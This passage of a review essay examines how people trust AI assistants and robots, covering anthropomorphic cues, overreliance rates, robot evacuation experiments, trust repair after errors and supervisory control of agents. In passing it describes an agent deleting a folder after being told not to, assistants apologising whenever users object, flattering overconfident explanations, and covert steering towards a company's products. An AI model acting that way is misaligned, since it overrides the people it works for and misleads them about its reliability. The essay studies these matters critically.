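Stated feelings had the largest effect on empathy. Participants' ratings of their own sympathy, compassion and similar feelings averaged 4.77 out of 7 when the chatbot expressed emotion and 3.26 when it did not. The human name and picture raised the average from 3.71 to 4.34, and emojis had no significant effect. All three cues made the messages people wrote more comforting. Coders scored how comforting the messages were from 1 to 9, and Li and colleagues analysed the logarithms of these scores. Converted back to the original scale, typical scores were about 1.7 with none of the cues and 4.4 with all of them. Stated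 feelings also raised willingness to help with tasks such as correcting a label from 3.76 to 4.11 out of 5, and were the only cue with a significant overall effect on it.

In a statistical model, empathy appeared to explain the effects of the name and the stated feelings but not those of the emojis. Li and colleagues think that emojis may trigger an automatic social response, as Reeves and Nass would have expected. Clark and Fischer's depiction theory better fits at least one participant, who wanted to make the chatbot feel better while saying that it "can't really feel emotions", much as a theatregoer can pity Hamlet.

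The order of measurement weakens the case that empathy caused the comforting. Participants rated their empathy after comforting the chatbot, so some may have reported empathy because they had just been kind. Messages also scored higher if they acknowledged the chatbot's feelings, and the factual version expressed none. Willingness to help was only a stated intention. The effect on what people wrote is still better evidence than a rating of how human something seems.

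### Whether to make assistants less human-like

Recent language models can write persuasively and with apparent empathy, infer users' traits from text and imitate conversation, often better than people can. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) ask whether designers should build on these abilities or restrict them. They warn that if users cannot tell such systems from people, others can use the systems to deceive and manipulate on a huge scale. In an article for the University of Sydney, they also point out that the same persuasive skill can counter conspiracy theories or encourage donations. Because they argue from other people's studies, they identify possible harms but do not show how much each humanlike cue contributes to them.

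Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, wants the cues removed or minimised. Its *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous* proposes, for example, that a chatbot should call itself "this model" instead of "I", and accuses companies of maximising human-like features for profit. It is unclear whether changing the pronoun would achieve much. The computer avoided "I" in both politeness experiments, but the results conflicted, and neither Kadambi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied the pronoun.

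In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind say the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but warn that users who form an emotional connection may come to rely on it too much and lose some privacy and autonomy. The evidence on companionship is also mixed. In *Tool or Companion?*, Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) mention short-term relief from loneliness and better mood, but also reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

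One reason to keep the cues is that they make a system easier to use. People found Kadambi and colleagues' least warm chatbot more frustrating and less useful. Li and colleagues suggest that people might correct an AI's mistakes more readily if it expressed some emotion. They propose showing the emotion only when the system needs help, to limit overreliance during the task itself. But their experiment did not measure whether people corrected more mistakes, and the chatbot's sadness came with a made-up story about dust and long hours. Willingness to help was already fairly high without the sadness. Asking users plainly to correct the label would probably get most of the benefit without making them feel sorry for the chatbot.

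Designers can remove some humanlike cues and keep others. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human and closer but did not measurably increase trust or usefulness. Designers of work assistants could therefore drop claims to share the user's feelings with little apparent loss of either. Warmth is a harder case, because reducing it from maximal to medium made no significant difference to how human the chatbot seemed, and removing nearly all of it would make an assistant worse to use. (Training warmth into a model, instead of requesting it in the instructions, is a separate problem.) Memory is harder still, because the same feature that makes an assistant seem to care also saves users from repeating themselves. Showing users what the assistant has stored would correct the false expectation of discretion while keeping the feature useful.

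A companion service cannot drop shared feelings so easily, because it sells closeness. Governments have begun to regulate such services. In China, rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Before then, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (*South China Morning Post*, July 2026) reported that the two companies, among the country's largest technology firms, were withdrawing products. Any such rule has to define what counts as human-like. A definition based on how a company markets a service could exclude a general assistant with the same tone and memory, while one based on the cues themselves could cover almost every chatbot.

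### Which effects carry over

The best-supported finding about robots is that human-like features improve how people see them. The effect goes in the same direction for assistants. Warm language made Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot seem more human, closer and more useful. The size of the robot effect does not carry over, because nobody can say how much friendly language is equivalent to a human-like face.

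Roesler and colleagues found no empathy benefit from anthropomorphism across robot studies, while Li and colleagues found a large one when chatbots stated feelings. The difference may come from the type of cue rather than the type of machine, since a chatbot's name and picture, the closest it comes to a robot's looks, had a weaker effect than stated feelings. If so, a robot that expressed its troubles in words should also get more sympathy than one that merely looked human. Researchers could test this by giving a robot and a chatbot the same script.

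These studies leave open whether the uncanny valley applies to assistants. They also leave open the predictions about unpredictability and loneliness, because none of them varied either factor in a study of assistants. Human-like features did not help people perform better with robots, but the studies don't show whether the same holds for assistants. Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings, and the Edinburgh survey collected only opinions. Neither recorded whether a warmer or more human-like assistant led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

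## Matching trust to reliability

More trust in a machine is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. Automation researchers studied misplaced trust long before chatbots existed, because trusting a machine at the wrong moment can cause a plane crash.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Calibration is the match between this trust and what the machine can do. Two of the paper's examples show overtrust. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust instead,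 rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on other factors. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do the job by hand. Questionnaires about attitudes can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh and colleagues, who measured how complacent people were about automation in general. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, and the others caught 18.7%. Since the harm comes from what people do, it makes sense to judge calibration by how much they rely on a system for the task at hand.

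Lee and See add two terms that are important for assistants. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. If a system's accuracy ranges from 50% to 99% and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Functional specificity is the extent to which someone trusts each function separately, as a driver might trust a car's cruise control but not its automatic parking.

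### Counting two kinds of mistake

Researchers can describe reliance with two rates. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Both rates also apply when a person approves or blocks an agent's actions.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |

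The user rejects 4 of the assistant's 80 right answers, an underreliance rate of 5%, and accepts 18 of its 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 90%. The user therefore accepts right answers (95%) and wrong answers (90%) at nearly the same rate. This is hard to see in the overall figures, in which the user agrees with the assistant 94 times and makes the correct decision 78 times, because only a fifth of the answers are wrong.

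To avoid wrong answers without rejecting many right ones, a user needs some sign of which answers are wrong. Knowing how often the assistant is right is not enough. If it gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who accepted 80 at random would match its average reliability exactly, but could still expect to accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A general warning would not help much either. If the warning made the user 20 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, overreliance would fall from 90% to 70%, but the user would reject 16 more right answers to avoid four wrong ones.

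A high overreliance rate can be reasonable. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, someone who accepts every answer has an overreliance rate of 100%, because they accept every wrong answer, but they get only one wrong answer in 100. Whether that matters depends on how long it takes to check and on whether the wrong answer is a film's release date or the dose of a drug.

### People who followed faulty robots

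The best-known robot evidence comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a room, and for half of them it navigated badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's own account, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and round in a circle twice before it reached the right one. While the participant sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit in red. It pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had used to enter.

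All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Because nobody refused, the experiment can't show how much a poor performance reduces reliance. The group that saw the robot get lost was also small, so the true refusal rate among such people could be as high as about a quarter.

The participants may not have relied on the robot too much. They trusted it just after it had proved unreliable, but in the main experiment it pointed them to an exit, which wasn't plainly wrong advice. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know, and a guide robot could help with that.

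The follow-up versions come closer to testing overreliance. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most people did not go back to the safe door they had come in by, and some followed the robot's directions. Following the robot in that case is much harder to defend, but the evidence comes from only a handful of people. The institute counts 42 volunteers in all, which would leave 16 for the follow-up versions.

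Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Someone who follows a robot for the last reason is relying on the experimenter. The setting also matters, since people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that the evacuation work left many factors unexplored.

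Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, also found a gap between opinion and behaviour, this time outside an emergency. Participants interacted with a home companion robot that worked either correctly or faultily and then made some unusual requests. Those who met the faulty robot considered it less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to make much difference to whether they complied. Compliance did depend significantly on whether they could undo the effects of a request. Participants had already noticed the faults, so telling them more about the robot's reliability might not have changed what they did.

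People don't always do what a robot asks, though. Robohub describes a student thesis project in which Serena Booth had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a student residence. Lone individuals helped it in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. Because the robot was unfamiliar and asked only a small favour, with no emergency and no experimenter in the next room, the study is a better guide to ordinary behaviour than the staged fire. It suggests that all 26 participants followed the robot in the fire study because the situation was very unusual.

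The experiments by Robinette's and Salem's teams seem to conflict with the wider literature, in which a robot's performance matters most for trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 10 papers with correlations and 11 with experimental comparisons. Trust had an average correlation of 0.34 with performance, which includes reliability and failure rate, and 0.03 with attributes such as personality and human-likeness. In the experimental comparisons, differences in performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations and differences in attributes by 0.47, though the first figure comes from just two studies.

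The way these studies measured trust explains most of the clash. Nearly all of them asked people for a single rating after the encounter, as Hancock and colleagues point out. Salem's participants also gave a faulty robot worse ratings. A robot's failures therefore change people's ratings of it much more reliably than their behavior. The effect on ratings carries over to assistants in direction, since Kadambi and colleagues' participants also gave more competent chatbots higher trust ratings. Whether the evacuation result carries over is an open question, because using a chatbot involves no smoke, no time limit and usually no experimenter waiting for the user to finish.

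### What people can tell from an assistant's answer

An assistant's user mostly has to judge an answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, and most answers came with an explanation. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

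The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Users do not normally see these probabilities, but researchers can use them to measure how strongly the model favours each answer to a multiple-choice question. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

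To score both sides, Steyvers and colleagues took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 for both sets of multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for the trivia. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on all three. So the models had usable information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the reader. (The user who accepted 94 answers out of 100 would score 0.525.)

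People also overestimated how often the models were right, at least on the multiple-choice questions. This is partly because the researchers picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. Anyone who expected more typical accuracy would have looked overconfident in the models. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a wide range from very hard to easy questions should have made that easier.

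Participants seem to have judged partly by length. In a second experiment, the researchers used explanations of different lengths, and people were more confident in the longer ones without becoming any better at spotting errors. Their score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a few words on how sure it was. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage wordy, overconfident explanations, because developers train models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer detail. (Flattery may have a similar origin.)

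In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. These averages imply that participants accepted roughly 78% of the model's wrong answers and rejected roughly 14% of its right ones.

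By the usual standard this is severe overreliance, yet the participants would have scored slightly higher if they had accepted every answer. Few of them knew enough physics or history to improve on the model's answers, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable were no better at judging them. Telling such people to be more sceptical would make them reject more answers and get more questions wrong. Scepticism helps only if the user has another source to consult, as people often do outside the laboratory. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* points out that people who make risky decisions weigh an AI's output against a clinician's guidance, what they already know and their own experience.

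All three models are old, and current ones would answer more of these questions correctly. Wrong answers would then be rarer but not necessarily easier to recognise, since a user who sees one error a month gets very little practice at spotting them.

### Whether conversation needs its own theory of trust

Most of the theory about trusting robots grew out of research on automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that this theory may be insufficient for chatbots. Factory operators, they say, learn what a machine can do from training, set procedures and long experience, so their trust follows its performance. Chatbot users instead go by fluent prose, a human-like manner, quick and consistent replies, and convenience. A pleasant or articulate system seems competent, which psychologists call the halo effect. Gulati and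 Oliver conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher than trust in industrial machines, forms faster and matches performance less well. They propose thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson who works for the company that deploys it.

This is a position paper without new data. Showing that people trust chatbots more, and sooner, than industrial machines would require measuring trust in both in the same way, which the paper does not do. The effect of length in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that users go by surface features. Kadambi and colleagues' results fit it less well, since competence mattered far more than warmth. But people can respond only to the competence they perceive, and a fluent wrong answer may look competent to someone who doesn't know the subject.

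Gulati and Oliver's account also oversimplifies automation. The pilots of the Airbus and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* were professionals, and they still trusted their machines at the wrong time. In the older theory, Lee and See start from the view that people respond to technology socially, and they say reputation, gossip and emotion help shape trust. They don't reduce it to a rational judgment of performance. They also base trust on information about how well a machine performs, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. The warning about salespeople concerns the designers' intentions, so the older theory already covers it.

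Users can learn less from experience about an assistant's reliability than about a robot's. If a robot has guided someone to 20 rooms and got lost twice, that person can reasonably expect about a 90% chance of success on the next trip. But suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on half of a user's questions and 50% of the time on the other half. After a few months, the user may have learned that it is right about 72% of the time. That average is correct, but it is a bad guide to either kind of question. The user has to know which kind they have just asked to judge how far to trust the answer.

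Lee and See's idea of functional specificity describes exactly this skill, so the concept carries over, but it is harder to apply to assistants. A machine's functions usually have separate switches or modes, and an operator can see which one is on. With an assistant, a question about a common drug interaction looks much like one about a rare drug interaction, and the assistant may answer both in the same assured prose. The scores of about 0.6 are what one would expect if the prose gives users so little indication of which answers are reliable.

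People can learn to trust a system less for some tasks than for others. The Edinburgh student who caught ChatGPT inventing references stopped trusting it to gather information. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a pilot study, with nine participants, of whether a robot's failure at one task damages trust in it at another. Participants tended to trust the robot more if its earlier failure had been at an unrelated task. The researchers call this result tentative and acknowledge flaws in the design, but it suggests that people can judge a system's reliability separately for each task when the tasks look different.

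Gulati and Oliver are therefore right about the practice but less right about the theory. Lee and See's concepts describe the problem with assistants quite well, but it is wrong to assume that trust will settle at the right level once people have used the system for long enough. That assumption was already doubtful for social robots, because Salem's participants recognised that a robot was faulty and still did much of what it asked.

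### Showing doubt and showing failures

If experience doesn't teach people how much to trust a robot, its designers can have it display how confident it is, or let people see it fail before they depend on it. Both methods could also be used with assistants, though the evidence is much better for displaying confidence.

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. People's confidence rose clearly at each step, for every model and both types of question. Plain words are therefore enough for a confidence display to change users' trust, without numbers or coloured bars.

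In that experiment, though, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, so a participant might read "I am sure" above an answer that the model had barely preferred. To see the effect of better-matched wording, the researchers reanalyzed only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

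That result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation. No participant used an assistant whose expressions of doubt were consistently informative throughout a session. People who did might learn to take "not sure" more seriously, or they might start ignoring it, as they do most warnings. In the multiple-choice experiments, the better-matched wording did not help participants choose more correct answers, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. An assistant that expresses doubt would probably help more if it also offered a source to check, but the experiments did not test this.

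Displaying a model's confidence can also only help so much, because that confidence is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers on realistic factual questions. Most results fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same kind of score as before. According to the paper, models can know their average error rate well but are much worse at knowing which particular answers are wrong. The user in the worked example has the same problem, since accepting 80 answers at random matches the average but catches few of the errors.

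The paper also estimates how many correct answers would be lost if a model withheld its doubtful answers. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers with 25 wrong, that means losing at least 38 of the 75 correct ones. Few people would put up with such an assistant, and a company that sold one would lose customers to a less careful rival. Marking doubtful answers instead of withholding them avoids this loss, as long as users have the time and the means to check them.

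Showing failures early looks like a weaker remedy, even for robots. In the evacuation study, people watched the robot get lost minutes before the alarm and followed it anyway. Robinette and colleagues found that only errors during the emergency itself deterred participants, and then only some of them. Early failures did reduce trust in the calmer simulations. Most people use assistants in calm conditions, so the remedy may work better there than the evacuation study suggests.

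With assistants, a further difficulty is choosing which failure to demonstrate. Showing people that an assistant invents a reference may teach them to check references, but it won't teach them to check its arithmetic. It may also make some of them unwilling to use the assistant, even for things it does well. A demonstration would probably work best just before a task of the same kind, much as the robot's errors had an effect only when they came during the emergency.

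Robot research offers a good design for testing this. In *The Development of Overtrust*, 110 participants imagined taking a robot on a 28-day safari and using it repeatedly. They first watched a video of it preparing food either successfully or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. A version for assistants could replace the imagined safari with a month of real use. The reviews would be worth keeping, because nearly everyone now hears a good deal about an assistant before using it. Researchers would have to count the right answers people accept separately from the wrong ones, because otherwise a demonstration that merely made people accept fewer answers of every kind would look like a success.

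## Trust after a mistake

A robot that has made a mistake can apologize, blame something else, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Researchers call these responses trust repairs, and most experiments on them follow the same plan. People rate how much they trust a robot, the researchers make it fail, the robot attempts a repair, and people rate their trust again. A comparison group sees the same failure without a repair, because trust may partly recover by itself.

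*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes how each trust repair is supposed to work. An apology expresses regret and invites forgiveness. A denial rejects the blame, often by pointing to another cause. An explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise turns attention to future performance. These repairs overlap in practice. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible components of an apology, including an explanation and a promise, so two experiments on apologies may test quite different messages.

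### Repairs in a simulated warehouse

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people in the United States load boxes with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number against a monitor. Participants gained a point for catching a wrong box and lost one for approving it, and the top scorers won five dollars. One group of 80 worked with a robot that made no mistakes. For the other four groups, the third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. In one of these groups, the robot said nothing about its mistakes. In each of the other three, it followed every mistake with the same attempt to repair trust.

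Participants rated their trust before and after each mistake. Before starting, they also rated how capable the robot was of having feelings, because Esterwood and Robert expected an apology to work better on people who thought the robot could be sorry. The right-hand column shows how much better trust held up for each extra point on the feelings rating.

| Response to a mistake | What the robot said | Difference in trust change |
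|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | +0.44 |
| Denial | It had picked the right box, so something else must have gone wrong | +0.32 |
| Promise | It would do better next time | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who think a robot has feelings may be more forgiving whatever it says, so apologies and denials need to be compared with silence. The link with perceived feeling is significantly stronger for apologies than for silence, but not for denials, so there is only weak evidence that perceived feeling makes denials work. Esterwood and Robert measured how much feeling people saw in the robot but did not vary it, so making a robot seem to have more feeling might not make its apologies work better. In an earlier warehouse study that Esterwood summarises, people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than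 a machine-like one after an apology, a denial or a promise.

Two more experiments in the series examined repeated failures, and their results are hard to reconcile. In *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), 100 people saw a robot make three mistakes, and the repairs significantly affected trust only after the second. *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023) had 240 participants, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023). After three mistakes, no repair had fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity, and denials were the least effective. Robert took this to support the adage in the title. But the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so the experiment can't show whether a repair would have worked after one mistake. The study with 400 people measured trust around every mistake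 and found no significant evidence that repairs became less effective with repetition.

Across the wider literature, attempts to repair trust help very little. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants. Every study included a group that got no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". *Having The Right Attitude* counts three earlier experiments that found apologies repaired trust and three that found they did not. A true effect close to zero, combined with modest samples, would explain this disagreement.

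### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

The average effect is small, but effects may be larger for particular kinds of failure. Esterwood divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. A robot fails in ability if it misreads a label and brings the wrong box, and in integrity if it knowingly brings a wrong box that is nearer and claims it is the right one.

Admitting fault in an apology damages trust more after a lie than after a mistake. Honest people seldom lie about boxes, so one confirmed lie is a good reason to doubt whatever the robot reports afterwards. Getting one box wrong is only weak evidence that the robot will get the next one wrong, since even competent people make mistakes. Explanations have the same problem as apologies, because giving the reason for a deliberate act also confirms that it was deliberate.

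The robot evidence broadly supports this. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error repaired every dimension of trustworthiness, while explaining a choice repaired only perceived ability. The results were no different for human partners. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that integrity failures mainly reduced moral trust and competence failures mainly reduced trust in performance. After either kind of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), where a robot failed people repeatedly, the most effective repair was compensation, which goes beyond words.

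Findings differ on whether a robot should accept the blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors restored the most trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other experiments in which an apology that accepted the blame did better than a denial, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. These findings can both be true, since a robot can mention a blocked corridor without denying that it got lost.

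With assistants, people may not agree on which kind of failure they have seen. An invented reference might be a competence failure, since the model produced a plausible citation that matched no real paper, but it can look like a lie to a user who expected honesty. The question is sharper with agents. An agent might delete a folder because it misread the name, which is an error, or delete it after being told not to, which looks to the user like a choice. Based on the robot results, an explanation should restore much less trust in the second case.

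Benevolence matters too, because a company may have its assistant steer people towards the company's products. However, Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted in a literature review that robot research had not explicitly examined failures of benevolence, so that research offers little guidance on how users would react if they discovered the steering.

### Repairs by language models

Few experiments have tested these trust repairs on language-model assistants. The two closest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, tested apologies, explanations and corrections, but not promises or denials.

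In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a reference, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving. Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies at a time, drawn from three types. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry" before the correction, the explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one acknowledged the harm.

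Overall, people preferred explanations and liked rote apologies least. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathy to an explanation. The explanation was that the training data contained stereotypes, and some participants took it as an excuse. This resembles the robot result for choices, though a biased suggestion is not clearly a choice. For the invented reference, no apology had a statistically reliable lead. That makes sense, because the explanation was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns without checking them. Learning that a booking went wrong because of a time zone helps users know what to check next time, but learning that the chatbot never checks its references gives them a good reason not to trust the next one.

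Participants said which messages they preferred in someone else's conversation. Every conversation also ended with a correct answer and a satisfied user, so the study can't show whether any apology restored trust.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page, or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

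| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but Drew kept more credibility by making its own. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility, which goes further than their design allows. They did not measure credibility before the error, and every group saw both an error and a correction. The results show that self-correction is better for a chatbot's reputation than correction by somebody else, but not that it restores what the error cost. (The main tests also correspond to 102 participants, not 120.)

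The robot studies can at most help predict which of the untested repairs will work better or worse, not by how much, because the warehouse participants could see every mistake and few users of assistants can. A denial should work worst, particularly when the user can look up the answer. Ashktorab and colleagues included a chatbot that insisted on its mistake, but only as an attention check. A promise should work about as well as an apology until the assistant repeats the mistake, and worse after that, since *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs.

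### Unnoticed errors, empty promises and cheap apologies

The warehouse monitor displayed the correct serial number, and participants earned points for using it. Esterwood and Robert also replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, so those who remained were probably more attentive than the average worker. Ashktorab and colleagues likewise chose only errors that a user could plausibly detect. But participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. An error that nobody notices does not reduce trust, so there is nothing to repair, and a correction may instead lower trust.

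This makes it important that Sen and Lee's experiment had no group of people who never learned that Drew was wrong about spinach. Those people might well have trusted Drew most of all, in which case a company that cared only about trust ratings would do best to keep quiet about mistakes. An assistant also has to detect its own error before it can volunteer a correction, whereas Drew's designers had planted the error and knew where it was.

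Promises have a different weakness, which is that they can be empty. The warehouse robot promised to get the next box right, but the researchers had already arranged for it to fail on the sixth and ninth boxes. An assistant's promise can be just as empty without anyone intending it. Within one conversation, the promise stays in the text that the model reads before each reply, so it may influence the next answer, but a new conversation may not include it. Storing a note about the mistake does not make the model better at the task, and a later update may change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the promise.

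Users may not realise this. One of Sen and Lee's participants said of Drew's correction, "It tells me that he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." Nothing in the experiment updated Drew's sources. Sen and Lee treat such remarks as part of how self-correction repairs trust, but here the repair depended on a false belief. A promise would be more dependable if the software around the model enforced it. An agent that has deleted the wrong file could switch on a setting that blocks further deletions until the user confirms them, which would work even if the model didn't remember why the block was there.

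People take each other's apologies seriously partly because apologising is unpleasant and may have consequences, such as having to pay for the damage. A chatbot has no pride, so apologising isn't unpleasant for it. In a 2023 example from *Beyond bullshit*, ChatGPT apologised several times in one exchange, at first in what reads like a formula. If an assistant apologises whenever a user objects, including when the user is wrong, its apology isn't evidence that a mistake occurred.

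Esterwood and Robert found that a robot's apologies worked better for people who thought it could feel. Ladak and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about as low as a rock's. Together, these results suggest that apologies from assistants will do little for most people. But in Ashktorab and colleagues' data, participants who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. However, choosing the nicer of two messages doesn't necessarily mean trusting its sender, and agency is different from feeling. Compensation avoids the problem because it takes money or effort even when nobody is sorry. An assistant's provider could refund a failed task, and an agent could restore the deleted files.

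### Whether repair does harm

Esterwood and Robert acknowledge that a successful repair can be dangerous, because if a robot cannot do a task any better than before, an effective apology leads people to trust it when they shouldn't. The warehouse robot, for example, picked the wrong box three times in ten whatever it said, so any repair that raised trust did so without making it more reliable. Esterwood and Robert also suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as capable of feeling, though they note that many scholars would call this deception.

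Trust can also fall too far. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot*, a release about the three-strikes study, Esterwood points out that a robot that has learned from a mistake may never get the chance to show it. Robert adds that workers may bypass such a robot and do their own jobs worse as a result. The same could happen with assistants. Suppose one is right 95% of the time but gets its second answer to a new user wrong. The user has seen it fail half the time and may give up on it, so an apology that persuades them to continue benefits them.

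But an assistant that is right only 60% of the time can make the same apology, and persuading its users to continue doesn't help them. Both sides are therefore right about some systems, and users can't tell from the apology which system they have. A repair is more useful if it contains something they can check. The time-zone explanation does, because users learn from it to be careful with bookings abroad and get no reason to doubt the rest. Experiments on repairs should therefore also count the right and wrong answers that people accept afterwards.

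In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions made people feel better about it after a failure but only partly repaired their beliefs about its reliability. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing it correct the problem. The paper recommends showing evidence, such as a photo of the workspace, and having the robot ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. An assistant could similarly show the passage that supports its corrected answer, and an agent could ask before repeating the kind of action that went wrong. This would limit the harm if the agent is still unreliable and let the user see whether it has improved.

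## Supervising systems that act on their own

Asking a person to confirm a risky action limits harm only if the person considers each request before answering. That is difficult when a system sends requests all day, and harder when it acts first and reports later. Robotics research on this problem is mostly separate from the work on robots' faces and apologies. Thomas Sheridan's classification of human-robot interaction, which Wang and colleagues adopt, lists supervisory control and social interaction as different types. In supervisory control, a person gives a machine a goal, lets it work and steps in when necessary. Much of the evidence comes from aircraft, industrial plants and search-and-rescue robots, where likeability is not a concern.

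### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale for how independently a machine acts, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. The levels in between differ mainly in whether the person can stop an action and whether they hear about it afterwards. Five of the ten levels are enough to classify most coding agents.

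| Level | What the computer does | What a coding agent at this level would do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Propose a command for the user to run |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Ask permission before each command |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | Show each command for ten seconds, then run it |
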